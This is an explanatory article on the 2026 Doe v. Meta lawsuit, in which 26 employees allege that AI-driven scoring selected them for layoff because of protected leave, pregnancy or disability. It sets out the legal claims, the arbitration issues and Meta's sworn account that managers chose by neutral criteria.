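# The 2026 Lawsuit over Meta's Alleged Use of AI to Choose Workers for Layoff: The Legal Claims

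## The May 2026 layoffs, the 26 workers and the form of their lawsuit

Twenty-six anonymous employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, filed *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on July 13, 2026. They allege that Meta used a group of internal AI systems to score and rank its staff, and that this process selected them for a mass layoff because they had taken protected leave, been pregnant or had a disability. The law forbids employers to punish workers for taking protected leave, which is time off for illness, birth, a new child or family care. Meta denies the allegation. Its spokesperson told reporters that people, not AI, made the decisions, and nobody has yet proved otherwise.

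The case appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in a layoff, according to *Ex-employees sue Meta for alleged bias in AI-led job cuts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by FBC News. Earlier suits over AI and employment mostly concerned hiring. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) mentions a 2023 case accusing the software company Workday of screening out job applicants aged 40 and over, and a January 2026 case against Eightfold AI over the profiles it generated of job candidates.

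### The layoff

Meta announced the cuts in April 2026. Janelle Gale, the company's chief people officer, told staff in an internal memo that Meta would cut about 10% of its employees and stop hiring for about 6,000 open roles, as Audacy reports. That was roughly 8,000 employees worldwide. Gale wrote that the cuts were meant to make the company more efficient and offset its other investments, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs targeting employees*. Lawyers call this a reduction in force, meaning a layoff that removes many jobs at once for business reasons.

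The workers' lawyers point out in the complaint that Meta had just reported record revenue and had committed to spending between $125 billion and $145 billion on AI in 2026, more than double its 2025 expenditure. They also write that Meta wanted to "remake itself into an 'A.I.-first' company" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). These points are context more than a legal claim, since a profitable company may lay people off. The workers object to how Meta chose whom to lay off, and do not ask for a ruling that it should have kept 8,000 jobs.

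Meta sent layoff notices on May 20, and the first separations followed on July 22. Some accounts confuse the two dates and report that Meta "fired" 10% of its workforce on May 20. The 26 plaintiffs received notice that day but still had their jobs when they sued, nine days before the first separations. Reuters had earlier reported that Meta was planning more cuts for later in 2026, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has since said that no further company-wide layoffs are likely this year.

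### The plaintiffs

The court papers identify the workers only as Does 1 to 26. They are engineers, managers, researchers and designers from California, Florida, Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania, Washington State and Washington, DC. Three law firms represent them: Lumen Law Center and Workplace Advocates, both from southern California, and Houlding Law, from Brooklyn. Lumen had announced earlier in the year, well before the complaint, that it was investigating Meta's use of AI systems on its own workforce.

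According to Finet, in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, each of the 26 workers says that Meta selected them for layoff within 24 months of their taking or requesting protected leave, or seeking a reasonable accommodation for a disability. A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job or its rules, such as different hours or a different desk, that lets a person with a disability or a pregnancy-related limitation do the work.

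In the Associated Press's slightly different account, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), every plaintiff took leave *and* requested or received a disability accommodation. Finet's "or" in place of that "and" looks more plausible, because many of the plaintiffs had been away to look after a baby. The difference matters for the claims, since a father whose only absence was parental leave has no obvious disability claim.

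Ortutay and Olson give the best breakdown of the group. Eight women had been on leave for pregnancy or maternity, and four men had been on parental leave. Another woman had taken time off to care for a relative, and later took bereavement leave. These 13 make up half of the group. Others had taken medical leave, including a man with a serious health condition who says a manager warned him against taking it. Four of the 26 also hold work visas sponsored by Meta, so losing their jobs could affect their immigration status.

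One plaintiff, a scientist, was on approved leave before giving birth when Meta notified her that it was eliminating her role. Tilo (2026), in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, reports her allegation that Meta selected her two days before the birth, the day before her water broke. The timing does not show why Meta selected her, because a layoff of 8,000 people would include some on leave under any method of selection, even a random one.

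The 26 workers are about one in 300 of those who lost their jobs, and they came together because they had taken leave or asked for accommodations. Their number does not show whether Meta cut people with such histories at a higher rate than everyone else. Answering that would require knowing how many people had such histories among everyone laid off and among the staff who stayed.

All 26 were still Meta employees on the day they sued, though many reports call them former employees, or "current and former" ones. FBC News used "Ex-employees" in its headline, even though its article explained that the jobs would end from July 22. The distinction matters because the workers went to court to keep jobs they still held. Once the separations began, the same request meant getting those jobs back, which is harder. In *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, an analysis Reuters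 published on July 22, Wiessner already describes the order they wanted as one that would put them *back* in their jobs.

### Why the workers are in court at all

Meta requires its employees to sign a mutual arbitration agreement. Arbitration replaces a court trial with a private hearing before a paid decision-maker, and under Meta's agreement each worker must go through it individually. Ordinarily, the agreement would have kept this dispute out of court entirely.

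But Wiessner describes a common, narrow exception in the agreement that lets either side ask a court to temporarily block an irreversible action. For example, a company might learn that a departing engineer is about to hand its source code to a competitor. An arbitrator might need months to decide who is right, and by then the secret would be out, so the company asks a judge to block the disclosure in the meantime. Theft of trade secrets is one of the usual reasons for invoking such a clause, along with the poaching of clients or staff.

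The 26 workers are instead using the exception for the layoff of at-will employees, whose employment either side can end at any time for any lawful reason. Their lawyers argue that a completed layoff is irreversible too. In a statement quoted by Ortutay and Olson, the lawyers list health coverage lost during pregnancy or medical treatment, leave rights that run out, shares that the workers would forfeit, and the consequences for people on visas. The main issue before the judge became whether such losses are irreparable harm, the legal term for harm that money or a later ruling could not put right.

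The workers have started proceedings with the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers such hearings, and arbitrators there are to decide whether Meta broke the law. The workers have also asked the federal court to pause the layoffs during the arbitration, but not to award damages. Any back pay or compensation would have to come from the arbitrators.

They asked the judge for two orders:

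- A temporary restraining order, which is a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* gives the terms: Meta was not to dismiss the workers or worsen their pay and benefits, and it was to preserve all its data.
- A preliminary injunction, which is a longer temporary order that lasts until the dispute is decided. This one would have stopped Meta from finalizing the separations until the arbitrations were over and an independent auditor had examined how Meta made its selections.

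Judge William H. Orrick refused the first on July 17 and said at an August 24 hearing that the workers were unlikely to get the second (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

The 26 workers are suing only for themselves, although Daily Journal's *Meta sued over alleged AI-driven layoffs targeting protected workers* calls the suit a proposed class action. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds the whole group. Meta's agreement rules that out, and Tilo notes that the plaintiffs seek no class-wide relief for this reason. Even complete success in court would have kept only these 26 people in their jobs, and the other roughly 7,970 would still have been laid off. The proposed audit is also limited to the plaintiffs. The auditor would recompute the selection scores with leave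 and accommodations taken out, then identify "any named Plaintiff" whose selection had no other justification.

### The legal claims

Even when deciding only on temporary relief, a judge has to consider how likely the workers are to win their underlying claims, so the complaint sets out the whole case. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, it is 71 pages long and contains 21 causes of action, or separate legal grounds on which the workers claim relief.

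Many of the claims rely on two ideas from discrimination law. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as sex or disability, and it requires proof of intent. *Disparate impact*, which does not require intent, means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral and that business need does not justify.

If a bakery chain cutting staff dismisses a baker because she is pregnant, that is disparate treatment. Suppose instead that the chain tells every branch to dismiss whoever baked the fewest loaves that year. A baker who makes 100 loaves a week and works all 52 weeks makes 5,200. A colleague who works at the same pace but takes 12 weeks of maternity leave makes 4,000 and loses her job, even though nobody mentioned pregnancy. If the rule removes women at a much higher rate than men across the chain, and the chain cannot show that it needs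 to count loaves that way, the women have a disparate-impact claim.

The loaf count might also violate the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA). The act gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid, job-protected leave a year, and employers may not treat that leave as a negative factor, as the law firm Holland & Hart notes in *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*. This claim would be simpler, because a baker would need to show that her leave counted against her but would not need to compare women with men. A single layoff list can give rise to many causes of action because each law applies a different test and calls for different evidence.

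The other main federal laws in the complaint are these. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans disability discrimination and requires reasonable accommodation. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and the Pregnancy Discrimination Act later wrote pregnancy into its definition of sex. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires employers to accommodate limitations that come from pregnancy or childbirth. The Miami Herald sorts the claims by subject, and its grouping, filled out from Tilo's list of statutes, looks like this:

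| Family | Laws the workers invoke | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | FMLA | Meta counted protected leave as a negative factor |
| Disability | ADA | Discrimination, retaliation and failure to accommodate |
| Pregnancy and sex | Title VII, with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act; Pregnant Workers Fairness Act | Intentional discrimination; unjustified disparate impact on women and caregivers; failure to accommodate pregnancy |
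| State and local law | California's Fair Employment and Housing Act and Pregnancy Disability Leave Law; civil rights or leave laws of Washington State, New York State, New York City, Illinois, Florida and Washington, DC | Much the same conduct under local rules; in California, also that neutral algorithmic inputs produced discriminatory outcomes |

Tilo and Finet add Pennsylvania to the list of states. The newest law in the case is California's set of regulations on automated-decision systems, which took effect on October 1, 2025, less than eight months before the notices went out. California defines these systems as computational processes that make employment decisions or help people make them. The workers also claim that Meta failed to test its systems for bias, in breach of recent rules in California and New York City.

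No single plaintiff is likely to have all 21 claims. A mother in Seattle can use federal leave and pregnancy law along with Washington's own statutes, but normally not California's regulations. A man in Florida who took medical leave can use the FMLA and perhaps the ADA. Because each worker must arbitrate alone, two plaintiffs could present quite different cases to their arbitrators.

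## The workers' case: scores that fall when a person is away or ill

The 26 workers may present different cases to their arbitrators, but they give the same account of how Meta chose people to lay off. They allege that Meta scored its staff on how much they produced and how much they used AI. Both figures fall when someone is off work, or too ill to work at full speed. The workers say Meta picked people with low scores and never adjusted for absence or illness. Meta denies that AI made any of the choices.

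Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the central passage of the complaint, in which the workers' lawyers write that Meta did not make its layoff list "through the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". They say it used a "constellation" of internal AI systems to score, rank and select people, so they are not alleging that a single algorithm did all three.

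According to the trade publication HR Dive, the workers' lawyers say the inputs were performance ratings, calibration scores, measures of productivity and output, "AI-native" ratings and AI token consumption. Calibration usually means comparing ratings across teams so that a strict manager's staff don't lose out to a lenient manager's. The lawyers argue that such scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave or someone whose disability reduces their output.

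The workers argue that the productivity figures acted as proxies, meaning that the figures measure something else but tend to vary with disability, pregnancy or family leave. The Miami Herald's *Former employees accuse Meta of using AI to target workers on leave* points out that the workers do not claim Meta fed medical diagnoses into an algorithm.

### The alleged systems

Metamate is Meta's internal AI assistant, built on a large language model, the type of AI behind most chatbots. Secondary accounts disagree about what it did. Hinckley Allen's *Meta's AI Layoff Lawsuit* (2026) says Metamate tracked employees' communications and documents, while Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* describes it as one of the "second brain" agents. The complaint treats these as separate systems, as does Quartz (2026).

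The workers allege that Metamate helped to score and rank people, but it isn't obvious how a chat assistant would do that. Managers might have asked it to compare their staff, in which case an AI would have been judging employees. Or Meta might have judged employees by how much they used Metamate, treating use as a sign of AI adoption. A person could do that with a spreadsheet, without any AI.

The "second brain" agents are AI programs that employees trained on their own files and messages. According to Finet, they are meant to replicate the employee's output. The workers name them among the systems that produced the list, but it is again unclear how the agents would have contributed. Meta may have used them to estimate what each person contributed or to see whose work it could do without, but both possibilities are guesses.

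The workers allege that Meta continuously collected keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email from company devices and used them to compute a productivity score. For engineers, the alleged inputs also included code commits, the changes a programmer saves to a shared body of code. Someone on leave generates almost none of this data.

The workers say the selection also drew on "AI-native" ratings and AI token usage, a count of the text a worker sends to and receives from AI tools. Meta allegedly displayed token usage on internal dashboards, which also sorted employees by how far they had adopted the tools, with labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled". Token usage is a crude measure even for workers who take no leave, because an engineer who gets a usable answer on the first attempt uses fewer tokens than one who needs five attempts.

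The CSR Journal's *Meta Faces Employee Changes Including Layoffs and New Management Systems* describes Checkpoint, Meta's new performance-review program, as a four-tier rating system, due in 2026, that Meta designed to spread ratings further apart. The workers allege that Zuckerberg told staff their reviews would take account of how much they used AI. Finet writes that AI adoption was Checkpoint's primary metric. Ynetnews' *Fired a day before her water broke* quotes the workers' phrase, a "core evaluation metric", which leaves more room for other factors. Meta denies using employees' AI usage to conduct performance reviews or choose people for layoff.

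Checkpoint is the most plausible way an AI score could have affected the layoff list. According to Carrier Management (2026), the workers claim that Meta relied both on performance reviews based partly on AI adoption and on tools that directly measured productivity and token usage. If so, a low adoption score could have lowered a person's review and so put them on the list, even if nobody choosing people for layoff looked at a token dashboard. Meta says its managers used past performance ratings, among other criteria.

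Finet also reports the allegation that numerous employees saw their Checkpoint scores drop sharply after a vacation or protected leave. The drop after vacations suggests that the score reacted to any absence, not only the kinds the law protects. It also suggests that the score depended heavily on recent activity, since a week or two away would barely change a half-year total. Such a score would probably recover some time after the person returned, so it would hurt people who were away shortly before Meta chose whom to lay off much more than people who had been back for a year.

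### The monitoring program

The activity data in the workers' theory closely resembles what Meta gathered through its Model Capability Initiative. According to Tilo, the workers allege that Meta deployed the program across the workforce and only later announced it under that name. They say it captured keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email, and in some cases voice, video and location. Hinckley Allen lists only keystrokes, mouse movements, click locations and periodic screenshots from work laptops, and adds that employees could not opt out.

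The Next Web reports the workers' complaint that an engineer, not a senior leader, announced Meta's program in an internal post few people were likely to see, and that no consent prompt appeared on at least some teams. More than 1,000 employees reportedly signed an internal petition against the program.

The program's stated purpose was to train AI by recording how people use computers, not to choose workers for layoff. *Meta Used AI to Target Disabled and Pregnant Workers for Layoffs* (Carroll, 2026) quotes a remark that Zuckerberg reportedly made at an internal meeting: "The AI models learn from watching really smart people do things." The workers themselves allege that Meta used the data to build AI tools, partly in a new engineering organization to which it reassigned staff without giving them a choice.

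This leaves a gap in the workers' theory, which depends on Meta having turned this data, or data like it, into a score for each person and then used that score in choosing whom to lay off. A company can record every keystroke to train a model without working out which employee typed the most. The program shows that Meta had data it could have used to calculate such scores, but it is much weaker evidence that Meta did so.

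Meta reportedly paused the program in June 2026. The workers' lawyers cite public reports dated June 22 that it did so after an internal security incident exposed employees' private conversations and performance data across the company. Hinckley Allen gives the same month and cause, but it may be relying on the same reports. Neither account cites a statement from Meta, so the pause is likely but not independently confirmed.

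The pause came a month after the layoff notices, so it can't have affected the list. The exposure of performance data may matter more to the workers' case. If Meta kept that data alongside the monitoring data, it is more plausible that someone combined the two. But a single security failure can also expose two unrelated sets of data.

### What leave does to a total

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A company counts the units of work that four engineers finish over 26 weeks. Ana and Ben each produce 10 units a week when working, but Ben is on leave for 12 weeks. Carl and Dana work the whole period. Carl is slow and produces 6 units a week, and Dana has an illness that limits her to 5.

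| Engineer | Weeks worked | Total units | Units per week worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 | 260 | 10 |
| Ben (on leave for 12 weeks) | 14 | 140 | 10 |
| Carl (slow) | 26 | 156 | 6 |
| Dana (ill, but at work) | 26 | 130 | 5 |

Ben's total is 46% lower than Ana's, although they work at the same pace. If the company lays off the two people with the lowest totals, Dana and Ben lose their jobs. If it ranks people by output per week worked, Dana and Carl lose theirs. Ben's 140 units average about 5.4 a week over all 26 weeks, so anyone who works the whole period at slightly more than half his pace will have a higher total.

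When the lawyers complain that Meta did not "neutralize" its inputs, they mean that it did not make this kind of correction. According to Holland & Hart, one plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score dropped after her leave because the system treated her time away as a gap, when it should have removed those weeks from the measurement period. For Ben, the correction would mean dividing his 140 units by 14 weeks instead of 26.

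Dividing by weeks worked might not be enough to correct AI-adoption scores. Suppose the company introduces a new coding tool just after Ben's leave begins. When he returns, Ana has had nearly three months to practice with it, while he is still learning. His token usage would be lower than hers even per week worked, and a dashboard might place him at an earlier stage of adoption.

The correction does not help Dana, who comes last in both rankings. Her illness slows her down while she is at work, so it lowers both her weekly rate and her total. The theory is simpler for people who were away than for people who were at work with a disability. Helping Dana would require a different target, a change to her job, or a manager who looked at what she could do and why. Ynetnews reports a related allegation that the algorithms used biased data to assess the accommodation needs of workers with disabilities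 and the importance of their roles.

Besides faulting Meta for not correcting the scores, the lawyers say in the passage Tilo quotes that it failed to exclude people who had taken protected leave or sought accommodations from the layoff selection, or to pause the system and review each case individually. Excluding those people would go much further than adjusting their scores, because Ben would then keep his job even if he were the slowest engineer in the company.

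Gizmodo's *Meta Sued For Allegedly Using Discriminatory AI In Layoff Decisions* adds that Meta allegedly knew of the problem and still took no such precautions. That would be a serious allegation, because what Meta knew is relevant to its intent. But the passage Tilo quotes covers only what Meta failed to do, and Gizmodo may have inferred that Meta knew.

Timing also limits the theory. An absence lowers a total only if it falls within the period the employer measures. The workers' leave or requests go back as far as 24 months, while the monitoring program began in 2026 and Checkpoint was due to start that year. Parental leave that ended in early 2025 would not have lowered a father's total in either system. If that leave counted against him in May 2026, it probably did so through an older performance rating.

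### The individual accounts

Several of the workers' own accounts also involve performance ratings. An engineer says that his manager lowered his rating and cited the "broken time" when an injury had kept him from working. His account is among the strongest in the case because, as he tells it, the manager openly counted the absence against him. It also fits the general theory well, since the lower rating could later have put him on the layoff list, even if no AI was involved.

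Another plaintiff, a manager, says that Meta demoted him after a medical leave. His performance review allegedly said that the demotion "followed his return from medical leave". ITPro's *Meta used a 'constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems' to target workers* reports that Meta put him on the layoff list 16 days into a second medical leave. A written review is better evidence than memory of a conversation, though "followed" could mean only that the demotion came after the leave.

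The most direct threat allegedly came from the manager who warned a man against taking medical leave. Ortutay and Olson report that the man had disclosed a serious health condition and disability, which Meta's provider had approved, and that Meta offered him no accommodation. Tilo describes what appears to be the same conversation in more detail. The manager allegedly said that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to termination, then proposed a "win-win" in which the man would drop the leave in exchange for a favorable performance letter. The manager also allegedly refused to put the threat in writing, to "avoid a paper trail".

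If the man can prove this, it would be evidence that someone at Meta linked leave to the coming layoffs before Meta made its selections. That would help his leave claims, but it fits awkwardly with the allegation that software rather than managers drew up the list. A manager who offers a good letter if a worker drops a leave request presumably thinks the letter will have some influence. The manager might instead have known how the scoring worked and been warning the man about it, but the offer and the refusal to write anything down make that less likely. Without a written record, an arbitrator may have to decide whether to believe the man or the manager.

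The scientist who was about to give birth has received more attention than any other plaintiff. Hinckley Allen writes that her layoff notice arrived two days before her due date, while ITPro and Tilo say it arrived two days before she gave birth. Either way, her leave would have reduced a half-year total only slightly unless it had already lasted a long time. Her case would fit the scoring theory better if Meta used a measure that reacted quickly to recent absences, as the workers say Checkpoint did.

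In one of two further accounts that Gizmodo reports, a manager on approved leave for a pregnancy-related disability says that she was the only person on her team whom Meta selected. A 10% cut would take one person from a typical team of ten, so being the only one selected does not by itself show that her leave was the reason. Her account would be stronger if her ratings had been better than those of colleagues who stayed.

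An engineer also says he was aware that Meta's earlier round of layoffs, in February 2025, included employees who had taken paternity leave. If they lost their jobs because of that leave, it would suggest that Meta penalized leave before it had Checkpoint or the 2026 monitoring program. Those systems would then be less important in explaining the 2026 layoffs.

The stories better support the claim that Meta held absences against people than the claim that AI did so. In three of the most detailed stories, a manager or a written review links the worker's leave to a bad outcome. Only the woman whose AI-adoption score fell after her leave describes a fault in an automated measure, and her account does not show that anyone used that score to select her for layoff.

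### What the workers saw and what they infer

The workers know some of these facts at first hand. Each knows when they took leave and when the layoff notice arrived. They have read their own reviews and heard what their managers told them, and some have watched their scores fall. Any of them could also have seen the labels on a dashboard, or noticed that a laptop had started recording their activity without their being asked.

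The workers have less direct knowledge of how Meta chose whom to lay off than of their own scores. The Miami Herald notes that the complaint lacks the formula, the model weights (the internal numbers that determine what an AI model produces), the source code and a full statistical analysis of who was selected. It is also unclear whether Meta adjusted its performance metrics for time away or used the same process on every team. A plaintiff whose score fell after leave has good reason to think that nobody adjusted that score, but she can only infer that the same was true of any figures Meta may have used to select her.

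The claim that Meta selected leave-takers "disproportionately" is also an inference. The workers cite a separate suit, filed in March, in which former employee Nicola Franché alleged that Meta was 2.5 times more likely to dismiss workers over 50 than younger ones, according to Ynetnews. A comparable figure for people who had taken leave would greatly strengthen the 26 workers' case, but only Meta has the records needed to calculate it.

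Their lawyers acknowledge the problem in a statement that Wiessner quotes, saying "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information". They asked current and former employees who know how Meta used AI in the selection to contact them.

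## Meta's case: people chose, by neutral criteria

Meta has disclosed some of that information in two sworn declarations by Linh Doan, its director of human resources business partner enablement. Doan says that business leaders used documented, neutral criteria to choose whom to lay off, and that AI had no part in it. If she is right, most of what the workers allege about software is wrong. But the criteria she lists include past performance ratings, and the workers say their absences lowered those ratings.

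In a much shorter public statement, a Meta spokesperson told Black that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts". The declarations carry more weight because Doan made them under oath and they contain dates and reasons that the workers can check.

### How Meta says it made the list

Meta submitted Doan's first declaration in July, when it opposed the workers' request for an emergency order. Sellers reports that she listed seven criteria leaders could consider: the job's level, function and location, the employee's tenure, specialized skills and past performance ratings, and the efficiency of the reporting structure.

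Doan's second declaration followed on July 23, after Judge Orrick ordered Meta to explain why it had selected the four plaintiffs who hold work visas. According to CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions*, Doan said that Meta set the criteria before anyone selected individuals. She said leaders then applied one or more of those criteria to a "decisional unit", apparently the group of employees from which they were choosing, and could not use any others.

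The July 23 list has eight items because Doan listed a person's most recent performance rating separately from their historical performance. She also used the phrase "spans and layers", which seems to be what she had earlier called reporting-structure efficiency. The phrase covers how many people report to a manager and how far an employee is from Zuckerberg in the hierarchy.

A director working this way would not need scoring software. If she had to cut three of 30 jobs, she might drop one role because the business no longer needs that function, then pick the two engineers with the lowest ratings on one job level. Another director might never look at ratings, because an office closure determines which jobs to cut.

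If Meta's layoffs resulted from many separate decisions like these, the workers are wrong to describe a single scoring process. Company-wide statistics would also be harder to interpret, because they would combine units that chose workers for layoff entirely by ratings with units that did not use ratings.

It is unclear who decided which criteria applied to which unit. A leader who could choose among eight listed criteria would have had some room to pick one that removed a particular person.

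### What Meta denies

Doan said that "AI did not select anyone for termination." She also denied that AI helped anyone make a selection, calculated performance scores, ranked employees or influenced the criteria. She said the criteria did not include AI token usage, measures of AI adoption or the data used to train "second brain" agents.

Doan states that AI did not assist *anyone*, which is difficult for one person to vouch for. Meta was urging its staff to use AI, and a leader could have asked Metamate to compare two engineers without telling human resources. Doan is better placed to describe the official process than to know what every leader did individually.

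According to CXM, she also said that neither human resources nor business leaders could see data from the Model Capability Initiative, the program that recorded employees' activity on their computers. She said Meta launched it on April 22, 2026, when the selection process was "already well underway" and some decisions were final. Meta sent the layoff notices four weeks later. If those dates are right, the program could have supplied only a few weeks of data, and none for the earliest selections.

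The workers allege that Meta deployed the program before announcing it under that name, so they may dispute the launch date. Meta's software records should show when the program began collecting data from each plaintiff's laptop.

Doan said that leave status, leave history, disability status and accommodation requests were not permitted criteria. Decision-makers also had no access to information about who was on leave when choosing whom to lay off. If that is true, it will be hard to prove that they set out to punish people for taking leave.

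Even without a database, leaders could have known who was on leave. A director, for example, would probably know that a designer on her team had been away since March with a new baby. How much the leaders knew would depend on how closely they worked with the people they were judging. A vice president choosing among 300 engineers might recognize few of the names.

### The four visa holders

The July 23 declaration is the only one in which Meta is known to have explained its choice of particular plaintiffs. CXM gives the reasons for each:

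| Plaintiff | Job | Why Meta says it selected them | Leave or accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe 4 | Scientist | Job level, then lower past performance than colleagues who stayed | On parental leave when notified |
| Doe 26 | Scientist | Job level, then past performance | Back from parental leave for less than two weeks when notified |
| Doe 9 | Designer | Lacked specialized experience that the business had come to need | Had an approved accommodation |
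| Doe 15 | Engineer | Rated "Met Most Expectations", which Meta treats as below expectations | Had a health condition and requested leave, both after the rating, according to Meta |

Meta's explanation is strongest for Doe 15. If his manager rated him before he became ill or asked for leave, neither the illness nor the request can have lowered the rating. He could still argue that he was ill before Meta knew about it, or that Meta would have kept a healthy engineer with the same rating.

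Meta rated Doe 4, a scientist, "Consistently Met Expectations" for 2025, so it laid off someone whose work it considered acceptable. Meta described that rating as the lowest that does not fall below expectations, and said that colleagues who stayed had performed better. A difference of one step in a rating could therefore have decided who kept a job. It would help to know when Doe 4's leave began, because a leave that began in 2026 can't have affected his 2025 rating.

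Doan added that Meta kept 13 other people in Doe 4's group who were on leave or had recently taken it. To calculate the layoff rate for leave-takers, we also need to know how many Meta selected. If Doe 4 was the only one, Meta cut one in 14, or about 7%, which is below the company-wide rate of 10%. If it cut seven others as well, the rate was eight in 21, or 38%. A fair comparison would also need the rate for colleagues in the same group who had not taken leave.

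The statistics for Doe 26 have a similar weakness. Meta cut nearly 40% of her team, and none of the others it selected from her group had a history of leave. So Meta laid off people for reasons other than leave, and anyone on that team was at high risk.

Doan's statement is consistent with Meta having cut leave-takers at either a higher or a lower rate than their teammates. Suppose the team had ten people and Meta cut four. If Doe 26 was the only one who had taken leave, Meta cut the only leave-taker and three of the nine others. If three others had also taken leave and kept their jobs, Meta cut one of the four leave-takers and three of the six others.

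Doe 9's case doesn't depend on ratings. A skills criterion could still disadvantage someone who had been away, if the business needed experience that colleagues had gained in the meantime. CXM does not report what experience Doe 9 lacked, or whether they had missed a chance to gain it.

### Why Meta says a court should not step in

Meta also argues that, even if the workers have a case, they don't need a federal judge to protect them in the meantime. At the July hearing, its lawyer, Erin Connell, said the workers were losing employer-subsidized health insurance, not their coverage altogether. She argued that such losses are typical damages, which workers can recoup later if they win in arbitration, Carrier Management reports. Meta called the threatened harm to workers on visas "speculation", a description that Manatt quotes from the judge's order.

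The workers had already stopped working by then. Meta said in court filings that laid-off employees lost access to its systems on May 20 but remained on the payroll. An order to keep the 26 in their jobs would therefore have mainly preserved their pay, benefits and visa sponsorship.

Meta opposed the preliminary injunction, the longer-lasting order, in an August 10 brief. MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026) reports Meta's argument that the workers can get everything they are asking the court for through the individual arbitrations they have already filed. Meta also argued that the injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations".

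The point about arbitration is strong for lost pay, because an arbitrator can award it a year later with little harm from the delay, but it is weaker for anything that depends on timing. An arbitrator who rules next spring can't restore the insurance a woman needed while giving birth, though the woman could recover the cost of replacing it.

The worry about precedent presumably arises because most workers at large companies sign arbitration agreements, often with the same exception for temporary relief. If a layoff counted as the kind of irreversible action the exception covers, workers could ask to pause any large layoff, and an employer might have to keep paying them for months while arbitrators decided their cases.

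That seems somewhat overstated for this case, in which 26 of roughly 8,000 people asked for an order. Future plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge that their claims were strong enough and that their losses were irreparable. Those requirements would defeat many requests even if judges accepted that the exception can apply to layoffs.

### Performance ratings as a route to the list

The workers and Doan agree that Meta used performance ratings to choose people, and Meta cited performance in explaining its decisions on three of the four visa holders. The two sides disagree about what went into the ratings, and the workers describe three ways the ratings could have gone wrong.

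The plaintiffs allege that AI helped produce the performance rankings. Their complaint, as quoted by Ars Technica, includes "algorithmically assisted performance ranking and calibration" among the systems behind the layoff list. Doan contradicts this, saying that AI did not calculate performance scores or rank employees.

Another possibility is that managers wrote the ratings themselves but gave employees credit for using AI. Doan's statement that AI did not calculate scores does not rule this out, because a manager can look at a token dashboard and lower someone's rating without any help from AI. CXM points out that the July 23 declaration does not address whether employees' use of AI affected their ratings.

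Wiessner reports that Meta, in court filings and statements the week before, denied that AI usage was a basis for performance reviews. Wiessner does not separate what Meta said in court from what it told the press, so it is unclear whether anyone at Meta has made that denial under oath. If Zuckerberg told staff that reviews would consider AI use, as the workers allege, Meta will need to explain how both statements can be true.

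The simplest possibility involves no AI. Someone who takes leave finishes less work, and a manager might have rated them lower for it. Ben, the invented engineer, worked as fast as his best colleague but missed 12 of 26 weeks on leave. His manager sees 140 units of work instead of 260 and writes "Met Most Expectations". Months later, a director who has never met Ben and can't see his leave record chooses the lowest-rated engineers for layoff.

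Everything Doan says about the selection could be true of Ben, who still lost his job because he took leave. A person chose him by a criterion fixed in advance, with no help from AI and no information about leave.

Two of Meta's safeguards would have made the mistake harder to catch or correct. If leaders had no access to leave records, they couldn't have known that Ben's low rating covered only 14 weeks of work. They also couldn't have made an exception for him, because they weren't allowed to consider leave. Doan says leaders assessed everyone "uniformly", whether or not they had taken leave, and part of the workers' complaint is that Meta treated unequal records alike.

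Holland & Hart similarly argue that a manager who simply approves an AI ranking built on flawed inputs adds little. They say it matters whether the reviewer accounted for protected absences and had real authority to override the result. The same reasoning applies to a director working from a list of other managers' ratings.

### What would remain of the workers' case

If Doan's account is completely accurate, the workers could not show that AI systems scored and selected them, or that keystroke data and token counts fed directly into the list. Much of their argument under California's rules on automated-decision systems would also fail, unless they could show that a computational process had helped managers write the ratings. They would also find it hard to argue that the people who made the selections meant to punish them for taking leave, because those people could not see who had taken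 it.

Carlton Fields describes the disparate impact claims as a challenge to the AI tools, which workers on leave or with disabilities could not use as much. If Meta did not use the tools to choose whom to lay off, the workers would instead have to show that the ratings themselves caused such people to lose their jobs at a higher rate.

The engineer whose manager reportedly marked him down for "broken time" could keep most of his case even if people made the choices, as Meta says, because he claims that a person counted his injury against him in a rating, and Meta says it used ratings. The man whose manager allegedly warned him that leave would lead to termination might also have a claim about the threat itself, whether or not it affected the layoff list. Claims that Meta failed to accommodate a disability while someone was still at work do not depend on how it chose people for layoff.

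Meta could defend the ratings by pointing to their dates, as it did for Doe 15. A rating for 2025 is also too early to reflect the monitoring program, if that began in April 2026, and probably too early to reflect the new Checkpoint reviews. This would be a strong reply to the claims about new AI tools but a weaker one to a worker who took leave in 2025, because a manager could have penalized that absence under the old system.

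The date of each plaintiff's "most recent" rating therefore matters. For Doe 4, Meta cited the year-end 2025 rating, which suggests that he had no later one. If other plaintiffs received a Checkpoint rating before Meta selected them, the workers' account of AI adoption scores would be more relevant to their cases.

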